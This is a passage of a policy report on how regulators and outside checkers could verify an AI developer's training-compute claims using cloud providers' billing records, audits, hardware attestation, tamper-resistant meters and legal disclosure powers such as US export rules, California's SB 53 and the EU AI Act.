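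Some proposals would have the provider report FLOP as well as hours. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes audits in which cloud providers would report each large customer's total FLOP twice a year, to help the US government enforce export rules. A provider that couldn't measure utilisation would use a default figure. For the developer's 40.8 million running hours, a default of 34% gives 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP and one of 40% gives 5.8 × 10^25. Two providers using different defaults could report different totals for the same hours, so the checker should ask for the hours too.

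The developer may also ask its provider to add a sentence such as "The customer used 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP to train its model." The checker should be wary of this, because unless the provider measured the work or its engineers took part in the run, the provider can only be repeating what the developer told it. Putting the sentence on the provider's letterhead would make the developer's claim look independently confirmed.

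Lawyers will probably want to insert "to the best of our knowledge". That is reasonable in sentence 1, because the provider can't be sure who owns its customers, but it would be a warning sign in sentence 3, where the provider can check its own logs. The checker should compare the signed version with the draft and ask about every change.

The signer should be an officer who can order staff to produce the logs, not the salesperson in charge of the developer's account. If the provider addresses the statement only to the developer, the checker may have no legal claim over a mistake in it. The provider may insist on capping its liability, which is tolerable as long as the cap doesn't apply to deliberate falsehoods. Unless a law or contract compels it to sign, the provider can refuse.

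### Forms of proof, from weakest to strongest

The checker will want something to back up the statement. These are the main possibilities, in rough order of strength:

| Proof | What it rules out | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Export forwarded by the developer | Mistakes in the developer's own arithmetic | The developer may have edited the file |
| Read-only access, or delivery by the provider | Edits by the developer | Missing accounts, faulty metering |
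| Digitally signed export | Edits by anyone after the provider signed | Missing files, faulty metering |
| Officer's letter | Innocent gaps in scope, such as free servers | Mistakes or lies by the provider |
| Accountant's report on the metering system | Many persistent faults in metering | Errors in this customer's figures |
| Hardware attestation | Fake or mislabelled chips, among those that respond | Silent chips, hours, type of work |

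The order is only rough because the proofs concern different things. For example, hardware attestation is the best evidence that a chip is an H100, but an ordinary export is better evidence of how long the customer had it.

The developer can give the checker a read-only login to its billing account, so that the checker can download the export directly. The login must be for the account that covers the whole company. If the provider sends the file instead, the checker should find the provider's contact details independently, because an address supplied by the developer could belong to anyone.

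To sign a file digitally, the provider's computer reduces it to a short code called a hash and processes the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the file came from the provider and that nobody has since changed even a single digit.

A signature proves who issued a file and that it hasn't been altered, but it doesn't prove that the meter was right. If the billing system never recorded the 512 free servers, the provider's signature on an export of 35.4 million GPU-hours would still be valid. The developer could also receive three signed monthly files and forward only two, so the checker should ask for a signed index that lists every file and its total.

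Large providers already hire independent accountants to examine their internal controls. A SOC 1 report covers controls that matter for customers' financial accounts, which may include billing. A SOC 2 report covers security and, if the provider chooses, other subjects such as "processing integrity", which means that a system processes data completely and accurately. A SOC 2 report without processing integrity is of little use here, because a provider with excellent security can still measure usage inaccurately.

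Either report should be "Type 2", meaning the accountant tested whether controls worked over a period. A Type 1 report covers only the controls' design and whether they were in place on one date. The period tested should include the developer's 90 days, and the checker should read the list of failed tests and excluded subcontractors. Even a perfect report wouldn't confirm the 44.2 million hours, because the accountant examines the system and may never have looked at this customer's records.

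AI-specific audits have a similar limitation. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026) call for an independent assessment at least once a year and for metrics that auditors can verify. But the guidelines cover security controls, such as keeping customers' systems apart, so a provider could pass without anyone testing how it counts GPU-hours.

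Hiring an accountant to test the statement itself would be better. The accountant could pick 100 of the developer's 2,560 servers at random and recalculate their hours from the allocation logs. If 5% of the servers had the wrong hours, the chance that the sample would miss all of them would be under 1%.

That sample can't reveal servers that the provider left off the list, and those servers could put the developer over California's threshold. To look for them, the accountant has to sample from *all* the provider's H100 servers and find out who was using each server in the sample. Suppose the provider owns 50,000 of these servers and left out about 2,000 that supplied the missing 34.8 million GPU-hours. A random sample of 100 would have about a 98% chance of including at least one omitted server. The accountant would still have to recognise it, which would be difficult if the provider had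 falsified the logs.

Avellar and Grunewald would like the US Commerce Department to accredit auditors for this kind of work, but no such accreditation exists. They rate audits of cloud compute as moderately effective and relatively invasive.

A chip that supports hardware attestation can produce a cryptographically signed report about its own identity or state. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains how this works on Nvidia's H100. Nvidia builds secret keys into each GPU at manufacture. When the GPU starts, it checks Nvidia's signature on its firmware. A protected part of the server's main processor verifies the GPU's report.

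If 16,384 different H100s sent valid reports on random days throughout the 90 days, the checker would have good evidence that the developer's cluster existed. But the provider could keep other chips from reporting, so attestation can establish only a minimum number of chips. It helps support the claim of 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, but it doesn't help show that the run stayed below 10^26. The checker also has to arrange attestation in advance, because a chip can't produce a fresh report for a past date.

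*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says Nvidia's protected mode doesn't support jobs spread over several GPUs, which would exclude any large training run. Nvidia had suggested adding this support in its next generation of chips, so the checker should ask what the developer's own hardware supports. Heim and colleagues hope customers will eventually use protected modes to prove facts about a training run, perhaps including its compute, without revealing their code. When Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024, nobody had fully validated these methods in commercial use.

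### Meters that an outsider can check

All the billing evidence depends on the provider's own meter. *BitBill* (Chen and Chen, 2014) classified cloud billing systems by whom the customer has to trust and proposed a Bitcoin-like network in which the parties could verify billing events themselves. Most research on the problem has instead tried to build a meter that neither the provider nor the customer can manipulate.

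Sekar and Maniatis (2011) argue in *Verifiable resource accounting for cloud computing services* that a customer should be able to confirm that its programs used the resources on the bill, and that this use was justified. An early design called Alibi placed an observer in the software layer that divides a machine among customers. Anyone relying on Alibi had to trust a huge amount of code, including the whole core of the Linux operating system.

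Later designs put the meter in an enclave, a protected area of memory that a machine's operating system can't read or alter. *VERICOUNT* (Tople, Park and colleagues, 2019) used Intel's version, SGX, and showed that protecting the meter isn't enough, because a dishonest provider can make the customer's program use more resources. The provider can start extra copies of the program, feed it the same input repeatedly, crash and restart it, or respond slowly to its requests. An accurate meter would record all that use, and the customer would pay for it.

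VeriCount therefore runs the meter inside the same enclave as the program, where it can record signs of these tricks. It also isolates the customer's code from the meter so that the customer can't lower the reading. Its prototype measured processor time, memory, input and output, and network traffic. Programs ran 3.62% slower on SGX hardware and 16.03% slower in simulation than the same programs in an enclave without a meter. These figures exclude the slowdown from the enclave itself.

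Time is hard to measure from inside an enclave. *S-FaaS* (2018), a design for metering short programs in the cloud, describes how an operating system can pause an enclave for any length of time and resume it without the program inside being able to tell. The operating system can also change the cycle counter the program would use as a clock. S-FaaS therefore includes a timer built on TSX, another Intel feature. A GPU meter would have to solve a similar problem, because counting accelerator-hours requires measuring time.

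In *AccTEE*, Goltzsche, Nieke and colleagues (2019) instead inserted counting instructions into the customer's program automatically. They tested this on volunteer computing, short cloud programs, and websites that use visitors' computers to do work instead of charging a fee. The accounting slowed programs by at most 10%.

These designs measure work on ordinary processors, but AI training happens mainly on accelerators. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) found in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that current GPUs have no trustworthy, tamper-evident way to record their own use. Even an H100 keeps no sealed log, and someone with full control of the server can reset, forge or suppress its counters. Attestation can help verify a chip's software, but it doesn't show how much work the chip did.

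Enclaves aren't completely secure either. Researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's and AMD's versions, and have demonstrated a low-cost attack on Nvidia's. Nvidia says its protection isn't meant to withstand advanced physical attacks, which the provider could attempt because it has the chips in its own building.

Monfared and colleagues tried to measure GPU activity without trusting the chip or its server. A challenger sends the GPU a puzzle and times the answer, which arrives late if the GPU is busy with other work. They tested puzzles based on guessing hashes, on long sequences of calculations that can't run in parallel, and on the matrix multiplication that dominates AI work. Larger language models running on the same chip generally caused longer delays.

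Another test fills part of the GPU's memory with random data and then, at an unpredictable moment, requires a calculation that uses all of it. On an H100 holding 60 gigabytes of this data, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer if the data had been moved to the server's ordinary memory. Someone who needed that space for a large model would have to move the data, and the delay would reveal it.

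| Design | What it measured | Cost in performance |
|---|---|---|
| VeriCount | Processor time, memory, input and output, network traffic | 3.62% on hardware, 16.03% in simulation |
| AccTEE | Resource use, from instructions added to the program | At most 10% |
| GPU puzzles | Competing work on the GPU | Noticeably slower language models, more power and memory use |
| GPU memory test | Whether 60 gigabytes of test data stayed on the chip | Almost no loss of speed, but most of an H100's 80 gigabytes is occupied |

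The memory test would be impractical during training, because training needs the memory. It could help check the 3.4 million GPU-hours that the provider reports as unused, if the provider switched those servers on for the test. But Monfared and colleagues didn't calculate how often any of their tests would give a wrong answer, and a checker would need that figure before accusing anyone.

### Reasons to trust a provider, and reasons not to

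In its prospectus, Anthropic describes its relationship with its cloud suppliers Amazon, Google and Microsoft as "multifaceted and complex", according to Forlini. They supply Anthropic with computing, compete with it, own shares in it, and buy its products. Anthropic warns investors that they could put their own computing needs first or learn things about its business that would help them compete.

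A provider that both owns a stake in the developer and competes with it might understate the hours to help the developer avoid costly regulation, or overstate them because it would be happy to see a competitor regulated. Amazon's interest as a shareholder would probably outweigh its interest as a competitor, but this is only a guess based on the size of its stake in Anthropic.

When a provider such as Google or SpaceX trains its own model on its own chips, its signed statement is not independent evidence for its claim about the compute it used.

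The best reason to trust a provider is that it sells GPU-hours, so it can't hide usage without also hiding revenue. At $2.50 an hour, the 34.8 million hours that would take the hypothetical developer over California's threshold amount to $87 million of sales. If the provider deletes the sale from its books, its recorded revenue no longer matches its bank account. If it records the sale as something else, the developer has to falsify its own books in the same way, and each company may have its own auditor. Investors can sue over false accounts, and the officer who signed the statement could face personal consequences.

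This protection is weaker for the largest companies. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon average $11.0 billion a year, and $87 million is 0.8% of that. An auditor who checks whether total revenue is about right could easily miss a discrepancy that small, and auditors usually worry more about overstated revenue than understated revenue. Financial audits also cover dollars rather than hours, so if the developer pays a fixed fee for a cluster or gets servers free, the provider could misreport the hours without changing any figure in its accounts.

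### Careless, friendly and colluding providers

How much these weaknesses matter depends on what might be wrong with the provider. It could be careless. It could be friendly to the developer, and avoid outright lies but choose whatever wording or method helps its customer. Or it could be colluding, with both companies falsifying their records. Fewer checks work as the provider gets worse:

| Check | Careless | Friendly | Colluding |
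|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculating hours from the export | Yes | Partly | No |
| Precise questions and an officer's signature | Yes | Yes | No |
| Comparing the provider's records with the developer's | Yes | Yes | No |
| Accountant's sample of all servers | Yes | Yes | Only if the logs are genuine |
| Records from chip sellers and electricity suppliers | For large errors | For large omissions | For large omissions |
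| Measurements by outsiders | Yes | Yes | At sites the checker can reach |

Careless providers can make billing errors, but most of the public evidence on such errors is old. Jellinek, Zhai and colleagues (2014), in *A Day Late and a Dollar Short*, rented small servers and other services from Amazon, Google and Rackspace and compared the bills with their own measurements. Some Amazon servers ran for about two minutes without charge. Two servers that ran for 120 seconds were missing from one of Amazon's reports, although its other reports charged an hour for each. Amazon also billed for 3.4% less network traffic than the researchers measured. Rackspace overcharged by 36.3% in a storage test because a drive that failed to delete properly kept adding charges.

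Errors of a few minutes wouldn't matter. If each of the developer's 2,560 servers had run for 2.5 minutes without a charge, the export would be missing 853 GPU-hours out of 44.2 million. The storage error is more worrying, since a server that failed to shut down could similarly keep adding hours for weeks. But the checker could find those extra hours by comparing the export with the developer's logs.

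Mistakes in preparing the statement are probably a bigger risk than metering errors. An employee might search for the developer's name and miss a subsidiary with thousands of GPUs, or copy server-hours into a column for GPU-hours. The checker should ask for the search that produced the figures and repeat the calculation. Avellar and Grunewald would have the provider add up each customer's jobs and compare the sum with the billed hours. That is a good way to catch honest mistakes, but both records come from the provider, so it wouldn't stop a dishonest provider.

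The reply at the start of this section, which reported billed hours accurately but omitted free ones, is typical of what a friendly provider might write. The provider might also leave out a data centre it operates for a partner, or pick a low default utilisation. Each choice could be defensible, and all of them would help the developer.

The checker should limit the provider's choices by sending every provider the same draft statement, asking for hours before any conversion to FLOP, and getting the raw rows behind each total. If a provider strikes out "free, for credits or outside our billing system", the checker has good reason to ask about free servers. Questions this precise force the provider to answer truthfully, refuse or lie, and a provider that is merely friendly to its customer probably won't lie.

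**Colluding providers.** If the provider and the developer are both willing to lie, the export, the signature and the officer's letter are worthless. Many of the verifiable meters fail too. Tople and colleagues assume that the provider and the customer won't collude, because one wants a bigger bill and the other a smaller one. But when a compute threshold applies, both may want to report a low number.

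The checker then needs evidence from someone else. Chip sellers know how many GPUs the provider bought. An accountant could add up all customers' GPU hours and the idle hours, and compare the total with what those GPUs could supply. To make the totals match, the provider would have to assign the hidden 34.8 million hours to another customer or record them as idle. That customer could deny having used them, and electricity records might show that the chips weren't idle.

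Checking electricity use works best at small sites. The hidden hours would take about 16,100 GPUs running for 90 days, which would draw 22 megawatts at the 1.36 kilowatts per GPU of SpaceX's Colossus 1. A provider could not explain that load as idle capacity at a 30-megawatt site. At a 300-megawatt site with many customers, it would be only 7% of capacity, and the provider could attribute it to another customer.

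A more precise method is to measure each chip's electricity from outside. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a coil around a GPU's power cable to record the current during 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference. A model trained only on the idling and inference recordings flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference jobs, typically within 3 seconds.

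This could test the developer's account of the 5.4 million GPU-hours that it says weren't part of the main run. If the developer says those hours went to serving customers, training during them would set off the alarm. But the system raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At the same rate, 20,480 GPUs with a sensor each would produce about 2,300 false alarms an hour. One false alarm is too few to estimate the rate well, but a large cluster would need a way to combine the readings.

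*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes another approach, recording the traffic. An outside verifier hashes and timestamps all data entering or leaving a data centre, and the operator must later show that its declared jobs match that record. The method is meant to expose undeclared work inside the cluster. The paper explicitly excludes the problem of undeclared hardware elsewhere.

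Both methods need access to the building, and inspectors can be deceived during a visit. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment in which US prosecutors accuse three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. The alleged scheme included showing inspectors non-working replicas, with manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, of servers that had already left the country. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to get the names and credentials of the company's representatives in advance, check the labels for tampering, and test that the machines work.

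## Legal powers to make a cloud provider disclose

The hypothetical developer's provider could answer the checker because the developer had agreed. Without that agreement, a private checker has no power to make a provider disclose anything. Governments have more power, but as of December 2026 neither US federal law nor the EU's AI Act requires cloud providers to routinely report how much compute their customers use for training. An official who wants the records usually has to ask the developer for them or find a general investigative power that covers them.

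### Consent and confidentiality

Cloud contracts protect a customer's code and data most strictly. Heim and colleagues write that under the usual terms, a provider won't access customer data without permission unless it must do so to maintain the cluster or comply with the law. Billing records generally get weaker protection because the provider creates them for its own use. But a customer that rents thousands of GPUs normally negotiates its own contract, which may make the prices, the amounts and even the existence of the deal confidential.

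Such terms often bind both sides. The developer may need the provider's permission to show the checker its rate card, just as the provider needs the developer's permission to confirm the hours. The checker should therefore get both signatures. The developer's consent could read like this:

> We authorise every company that supplied us or our affiliates with accelerators between March 1 and May 30, 2026 to give the checker our contracts, usage exports, credit ledgers and server-allocation logs for that period, and to answer questions about these records. The companies may reply without showing us their answers first. We release them from any duty of confidentiality to us that would prevent this. We will not withdraw this permission before May 30, 2027.

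The consent covers every supplier but leaves out code, training data and the model itself, which should make it easier to sign.

A developer's permission to disclose doesn't oblige its cloud provider to answer questions. A developer that expects to be checked can put a duty to answer into its cloud contract before it signs, while the provider still wants the sale.

Financial auditors have long confirmed bank balances in a similar way. The client authorises its bank to disclose the balance, and the bank replies directly to the auditor. A legislature could require large AI developers to file a standing consent of this kind, and could make any conflicting confidentiality term unenforceable. A government that buys AI services might be able to ask for the same consent in its purchasing contracts without a new law. If every developer had to sign, the checker wouldn't have to guess why one had refused.

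### Subpoenas and billing records

US officials can demand records without consent, but the procedure depends on what they want. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 covers companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public. It separates the content that a customer stores or processes from the provider's records about the customer:

| Information | What officials need if the customer doesn't consent |
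|---|---|
| Name, address, length and types of service, session times, means of payment | A subpoena |
| Other records about the customer, probably including a detailed usage export | A court order, based on specific facts that make the records relevant to a criminal investigation |
| Training code, datasets and model weights | In practice, a search warrant |

A subpoena would confirm that the hypothetical developer was a customer, during what period, and how it paid. It might also show that the developer rented H100 servers, if that counts as a type of service. Getting the hourly rows behind the 44.2 million GPU-hours probably takes a court order, which requires a link to a criminal investigation. That requirement is a poor fit for compute thresholds, because the penalties in California's SB 53 are civil.

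How the act applies to GPU bills seems unsettled. A provider that leases a whole cluster privately might not count as serving the public, and then an ordinary subpoena could perhaps reach everything.

The act allows disclosure if the developer consents. It is also more lenient towards private checkers than towards officials. It lets a provider give a private person billing records, though not content, so the obstacle is usually the contract.

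Officials can require a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, and then for another 90, while they seek an order. They should do this early because a provider may keep invoices for years but delete detailed hardware measurements much sooner.

A provider that ignores a valid order risks contempt of court. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires providers under US jurisdiction to produce records they control, even if they are stored abroad.

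Some agencies have broader powers in their own fields. In 2024 the FTC used section 6(b) of the FTC Act to order Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet to describe their AI partnerships. That section lets it demand special reports from companies without suspecting a violation. The penalty for a late report is a daily fine, originally $100 and since raised for inflation, which would matter little to a large cloud company. The Securities and Exchange Commission can subpoena a supplier's records if it is formally investigating a false statement to investors, which could include a false compute figure in a prospectus. Neither agency is responsible for checking compute thresholds.

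### Laws and orders aimed at AI

The measures written with AI in mind mostly put the duty on developers:

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who has to disclose | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, reports on models and clusters | Revoked January 2025 | Developers and owners of very large clusters | $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both, under the Defense Production Act |
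| US proposal on foreign cloud customers | Apparently never finalised | US cloud providers and their foreign resellers | Civil fine of a set sum or twice the transaction's value, whichever is higher; up to 20 years in prison for a wilful violation |
| US export rule on remote access | In force since November 19, 2026 | Chip exporters and overseas data centres | Much the same as for the proposal |
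| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Frontier developers | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Large frontier developers | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Commission can fine since August 2026 | Developers of general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

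President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. It also required anyone with a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second to report its existence, location and total computing power. The US government could therefore have compared the developers' reports with those of the cluster owners.

It still wouldn't have received a report on the hypothetical run. A cluster needs about 50,500 H100s to reach the reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second at peak 8-bit speed, and the developer rented 20,480. The developer claimed a total of 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which is half the threshold for reporting a model. Heim and colleagues pointed out that the order also specified no method for verifying what developers reported.

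The order's reporting duty for cloud providers was in its section on foreign customers. That section directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US providers to report any foreign person who used their servers to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, set out those rules in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (January 2024). It combined two duties from different presidential orders.

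The first was customer identification, which would have required providers to verify who their foreign customers were, whatever those customers used the servers for. In comments on an earlier notice, companies said that providers collected no uniform set of data from new customers, although they normally asked for an email address and a payment method. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Proposes Rulemaking on Infrastructure as a Service, Artificial Intelligence*, a law firm's summary, explains that foreign resellers would have needed identification programmes too. This would have helped in cases where the provider knows only the reseller's name.

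The second duty was to report large training runs. A provider would have had 15 days to report after the transaction, or after learning of it, according to Nixon Peabody's *Overview of the new rules regulating infrastructure as a service* (2024). Knowing about a transaction included being aware that it was highly probable, so a provider couldn't avoid reporting by choosing not to ask. The duty also covered transactions that could result in such a run, so a big enough rental might have counted before any training began.

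At a minimum, the report had to identify the foreign customer and disclose that the training run existed. It didn't have to include accelerator-hours unless the final rules required them. Commerce would have defined the technical conditions that made a model reportable. The fine could have been twice the transaction's value, or about $221 million for a contract equal to the hypothetical developer's $110.6 million in charges.

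President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 of 2023, the basis for the training reports, on January 20, 2025. The customer identification duty came from Executive Order 13984 of January 2021. A presidential notice of March 2026, published by GovInfo, names both orders but mentions a revocation only for Executive Order 14110. Commerce could therefore still bring back customer identification under Executive Order 13984.

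The Commerce Department doesn't seem to have tried to finish its proposed know-your-customer rule for cloud providers. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, listed the proposal as unfinished in a version based on a March 2025 copy. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a 2026 summary of Commerce's trade-related plans, doesn't mention the proposal. It does list a possible rule on data-centre transactions, with no action expected for at least a year. Commerce may not have dropped the know-your-customer proposal, since the summary is only a partial list, but providers probably won't have to report under it soon.

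Even if finalized, the rule would have covered only foreign customers, because its legal basis, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, applies to dealings with foreign persons during a declared national emergency. The Defense Production Act covers domestic companies, but Heim and colleagues judged that its power to collect information for industrial surveys did not extend to continuous reporting and verification, and they expected the US to need new legislation.

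### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The US government has since used export controls to address cloud customers again. Those controls had long let Chinese companies rent advanced chips that they couldn't buy. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Commerce Department took the view in 2009 and again in 2014 that the export rules didn't cover providing cloud computing capacity.

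The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule to close this route. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies that are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

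Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed in TFLOP/s by the number of bits in each operation:

**H100: 989 × 16 = 15,824 units**

**12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 = about 758 H100s**

That is 95 eight-GPU servers, compared with the hypothetical developer's 2,560. 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation in 16-bit precision, so the rule applies to customers far too small to matter for California's threshold. The rule also adds together data centres that share work over a network, so an operator can't stay below the limit by spreading chips over several buildings.

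The licence requirement also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after the chips arrive. Data centres that already served them before the rule was published have until about February 17, 2027 to get a licence. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that overseas data centres serving these countries must identify their end users.

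The rule should give someone checking compute better records of who rents chips and roughly how many. But it governs access, and doesn't require records of hours used or of any model's training compute. It targets data centres outside the United States, so it won't help with an American developer that rents from an American site.

Commerce can also ask suppliers about their customers when it suspects a violation. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese firms. By June, according to the government, Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed and agents had visited its sites. The law behind the export rules lets Commerce demand records and issue subpoenas, so suppliers have good reason to answer.

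A narrower condition applies to chips that the US allows into China. Licensing terms published in January 2026 require the recipient to run "rigorous" customer checks to stop unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026).

Congress is considering further measures. The House has passed a bill by Representative Michael Lawler to extend export controls to remote access, as ABC News reports, and senators have proposed that Commerce track AI chips. A third bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Even voluntary reporting needs a law because the Stored Communications Act generally forbids providers from giving customer records to the government without consent or legal process, and a provider that misjudges an exception can be sued.

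### California and New York

SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose duties on companies that develop frontier models. Amazon or Google could be covered as the developer of its own model, but neither law requires a cloud provider to report on its customers.

California's SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough compute to train a covered model, and to assess whether those customers intended to train one. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

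California's Attorney General can still seek information from a provider indirectly, through an investigation, because state law allows investigative subpoenas to third parties. If the Attorney General suspected that a developer had understated its compute to avoid SB 53, they could subpoena the provider for at least the dates and types of service. The federal limits on fuller records would still apply. The Attorney General would also need a reason to investigate, and a developer that says it is below the threshold publishes no calculation that might provide one.

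### The EU's power to ask questions

In the AI Act, "provider" means the company that develops a model and puts it on the market, whereas in a cloud contract it means the cloud company. Under Article 91, the European Commission can ask the model's developer for the documentation the act requires, and for any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The required documentation includes the model's training compute and training time. A request must give its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and mention the fines for false or incomplete answers. The act's scientific panel of independent experts can also prompt a request.

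Article 92 also lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model if the answers aren't enough or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk. The office can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model through a programming interface or to its source code. An evaluation could establish the number format used in the hypothetical run, which a cloud bill can't show.

The European Commission can probably use Article 91 of the EU AI Act to get a developer's cloud bills, since they would help it assess the developer's compute figure. Most documentation duties apply to general-purpose models both above and below the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, though some open-source models are exempt. The Commission can therefore question a developer that claims 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold. California has no equivalent routine power.

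Neither article binds a cloud company in its role as a supplier. Under these articles, the Commission could ask Microsoft about a model that Microsoft developed, but not about how many hours OpenAI rented. The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, gives the Commission a wider power. Under Article 67 of that act, it can demand information from the platform and from any other business that may reasonably know about a suspected violation.

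The Commission can partly make up for this by asking the developer to obtain a signed statement from its cloud provider. The developer would then risk a fine if it knowingly or carelessly passed on false information. But the provider could refuse, and it is unclear whether "information" covers a signed consent that would let the Commission question the provider directly.

The Commission gained the power to issue fines in this area on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties took effect. Providers of models that were on the European market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so arguments about those models' compute may have to wait until then.

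### The case for making providers keep records

None of these laws gives cloud providers a general role in checking compute claims. Egan and Heim proposed such a role in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), basing it on the rules that make banks identify their customers.

Under this scheme, a provider would track each large customer's accumulated compute. Before a customer crossed a set threshold, the provider would verify the company and its owners, ask in general terms what the compute was for, and keep the records. It would watch for customers whose use didn't fit the stated purpose, such as one that had rented chips to serve a model but seemed to be training one. It would report to the government only customers that matched a "high-risk" profile.

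Heim and colleagues wanted the scheme to cover domestic developers too, so that officials could compare a developer's report with its provider's records. They pointed out that airlines and telephone companies already keep records for governments. They would also let providers cut off customers who broke the rules. Checking a compute figure doesn't require the power to cut customers off, which is the power most likely to make providers and customers resist the scheme.

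The US rule requiring banks to report large cash transactions is a model for compute reporting, but for more than a decade after it was introduced, regulators didn't enforce it and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Compliance also became expensive, costing US financial institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022. Egan and Heim think a compute scheme would be far cheaper because it would cover only a few very large customers. Their argument is convincing if the reporting threshold is near the frontier, but the 2024 proposal to identify every foreign cloud customer would have lost most of this cost advantage.

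Companies worry that a provider with a duty to monitor will start looking at their data. Egan and Heim reply that chip-hours, chip types and network layout are enough, and that the provider already has them. This is right about monitoring usage but less so about identity checks, because their suggested list includes the home addresses, birth dates and identification numbers of a company's owners and key staff. European courts have twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States, so reports on European customers would probably face a legal challenge.

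The date and size of a training run can be trade secrets, since a competitor could learn a lot from them. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, instead of sending everything to the government. But a provider that can't see the number format or utilisation may be unable to tell whether a customer has crossed a threshold. Requiring providers to keep the allocation logs for several years, and release them on a lawful request, would disclose less and involve less judgement.

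Egan and Heim acknowledge that antitrust law may restrict what competing providers tell each other, even when the aim is to catch a customer who splits a training run between them. In separate advice to the Commerce Department, they suggested that providers report to the government every six months how much compute customers in each region had contracted for. Information would flow only from companies to the government, which should reduce the antitrust risk. Regional totals wouldn't identify a developer, but they might help officials decide which regions to examine.

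Some companies told Commerce that the threat of restrictions would send foreign customers to foreign clouds. Others thought malicious customers would get around identity checks. Heim and Egan shared the first concern, so they opposed a blanket ban on Chinese access to US clouds. They preferred to restrict named companies and monitor the rest, partly because a provider can cut off a customer's access to rented chips, which isn't possible once chips are exported.

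Heim and colleagues propose that, in the longer term, allied countries adopt the same rules and make access to advanced chips conditional on them. This would work only while those countries lead in making the chips. The November 2026 rule also relies on control over chips, since it applies to US-controlled chips in data centres around the world. To avoid it completely, a customer would need a cloud built on other chips.

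A provider with data centres in several countries may have to break one country's law to obey another's. The CLOUD Act can require it to produce records stored in Europe, while the EU's Data Act requires cloud providers to prevent foreign government access that would conflict with EU law. China's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement bodies without official approval. Heim and colleagues also mention China's National Intelligence Law, which requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work when directed to.

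Foreign customers have reasons to distrust American providers too. Heim and colleagues report that in 2022 the US government used a surveillance law to order Microsoft to provide access to at least 42,000 accounts. They suggest that a provider could report to the government of the allied country where its customer is based, which would then share some of the information with the United States. This seems workable for a German developer that rents from Amazon, but it would not help with a Chinese developer on a Chinese cloud, because an outside checker would depend on the Chinese government's cooperation.

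**In-house compute.** A duty on cloud providers doesn't produce independent records when a developer trains on its own chips. Egan and Heim would consider defining "compute provider" broadly enough to include companies that use their own hardware. Those companies would then have to keep the same records as a commercial cloud. Heim and colleagues add that governments could license large compute providers on condition that they comply.
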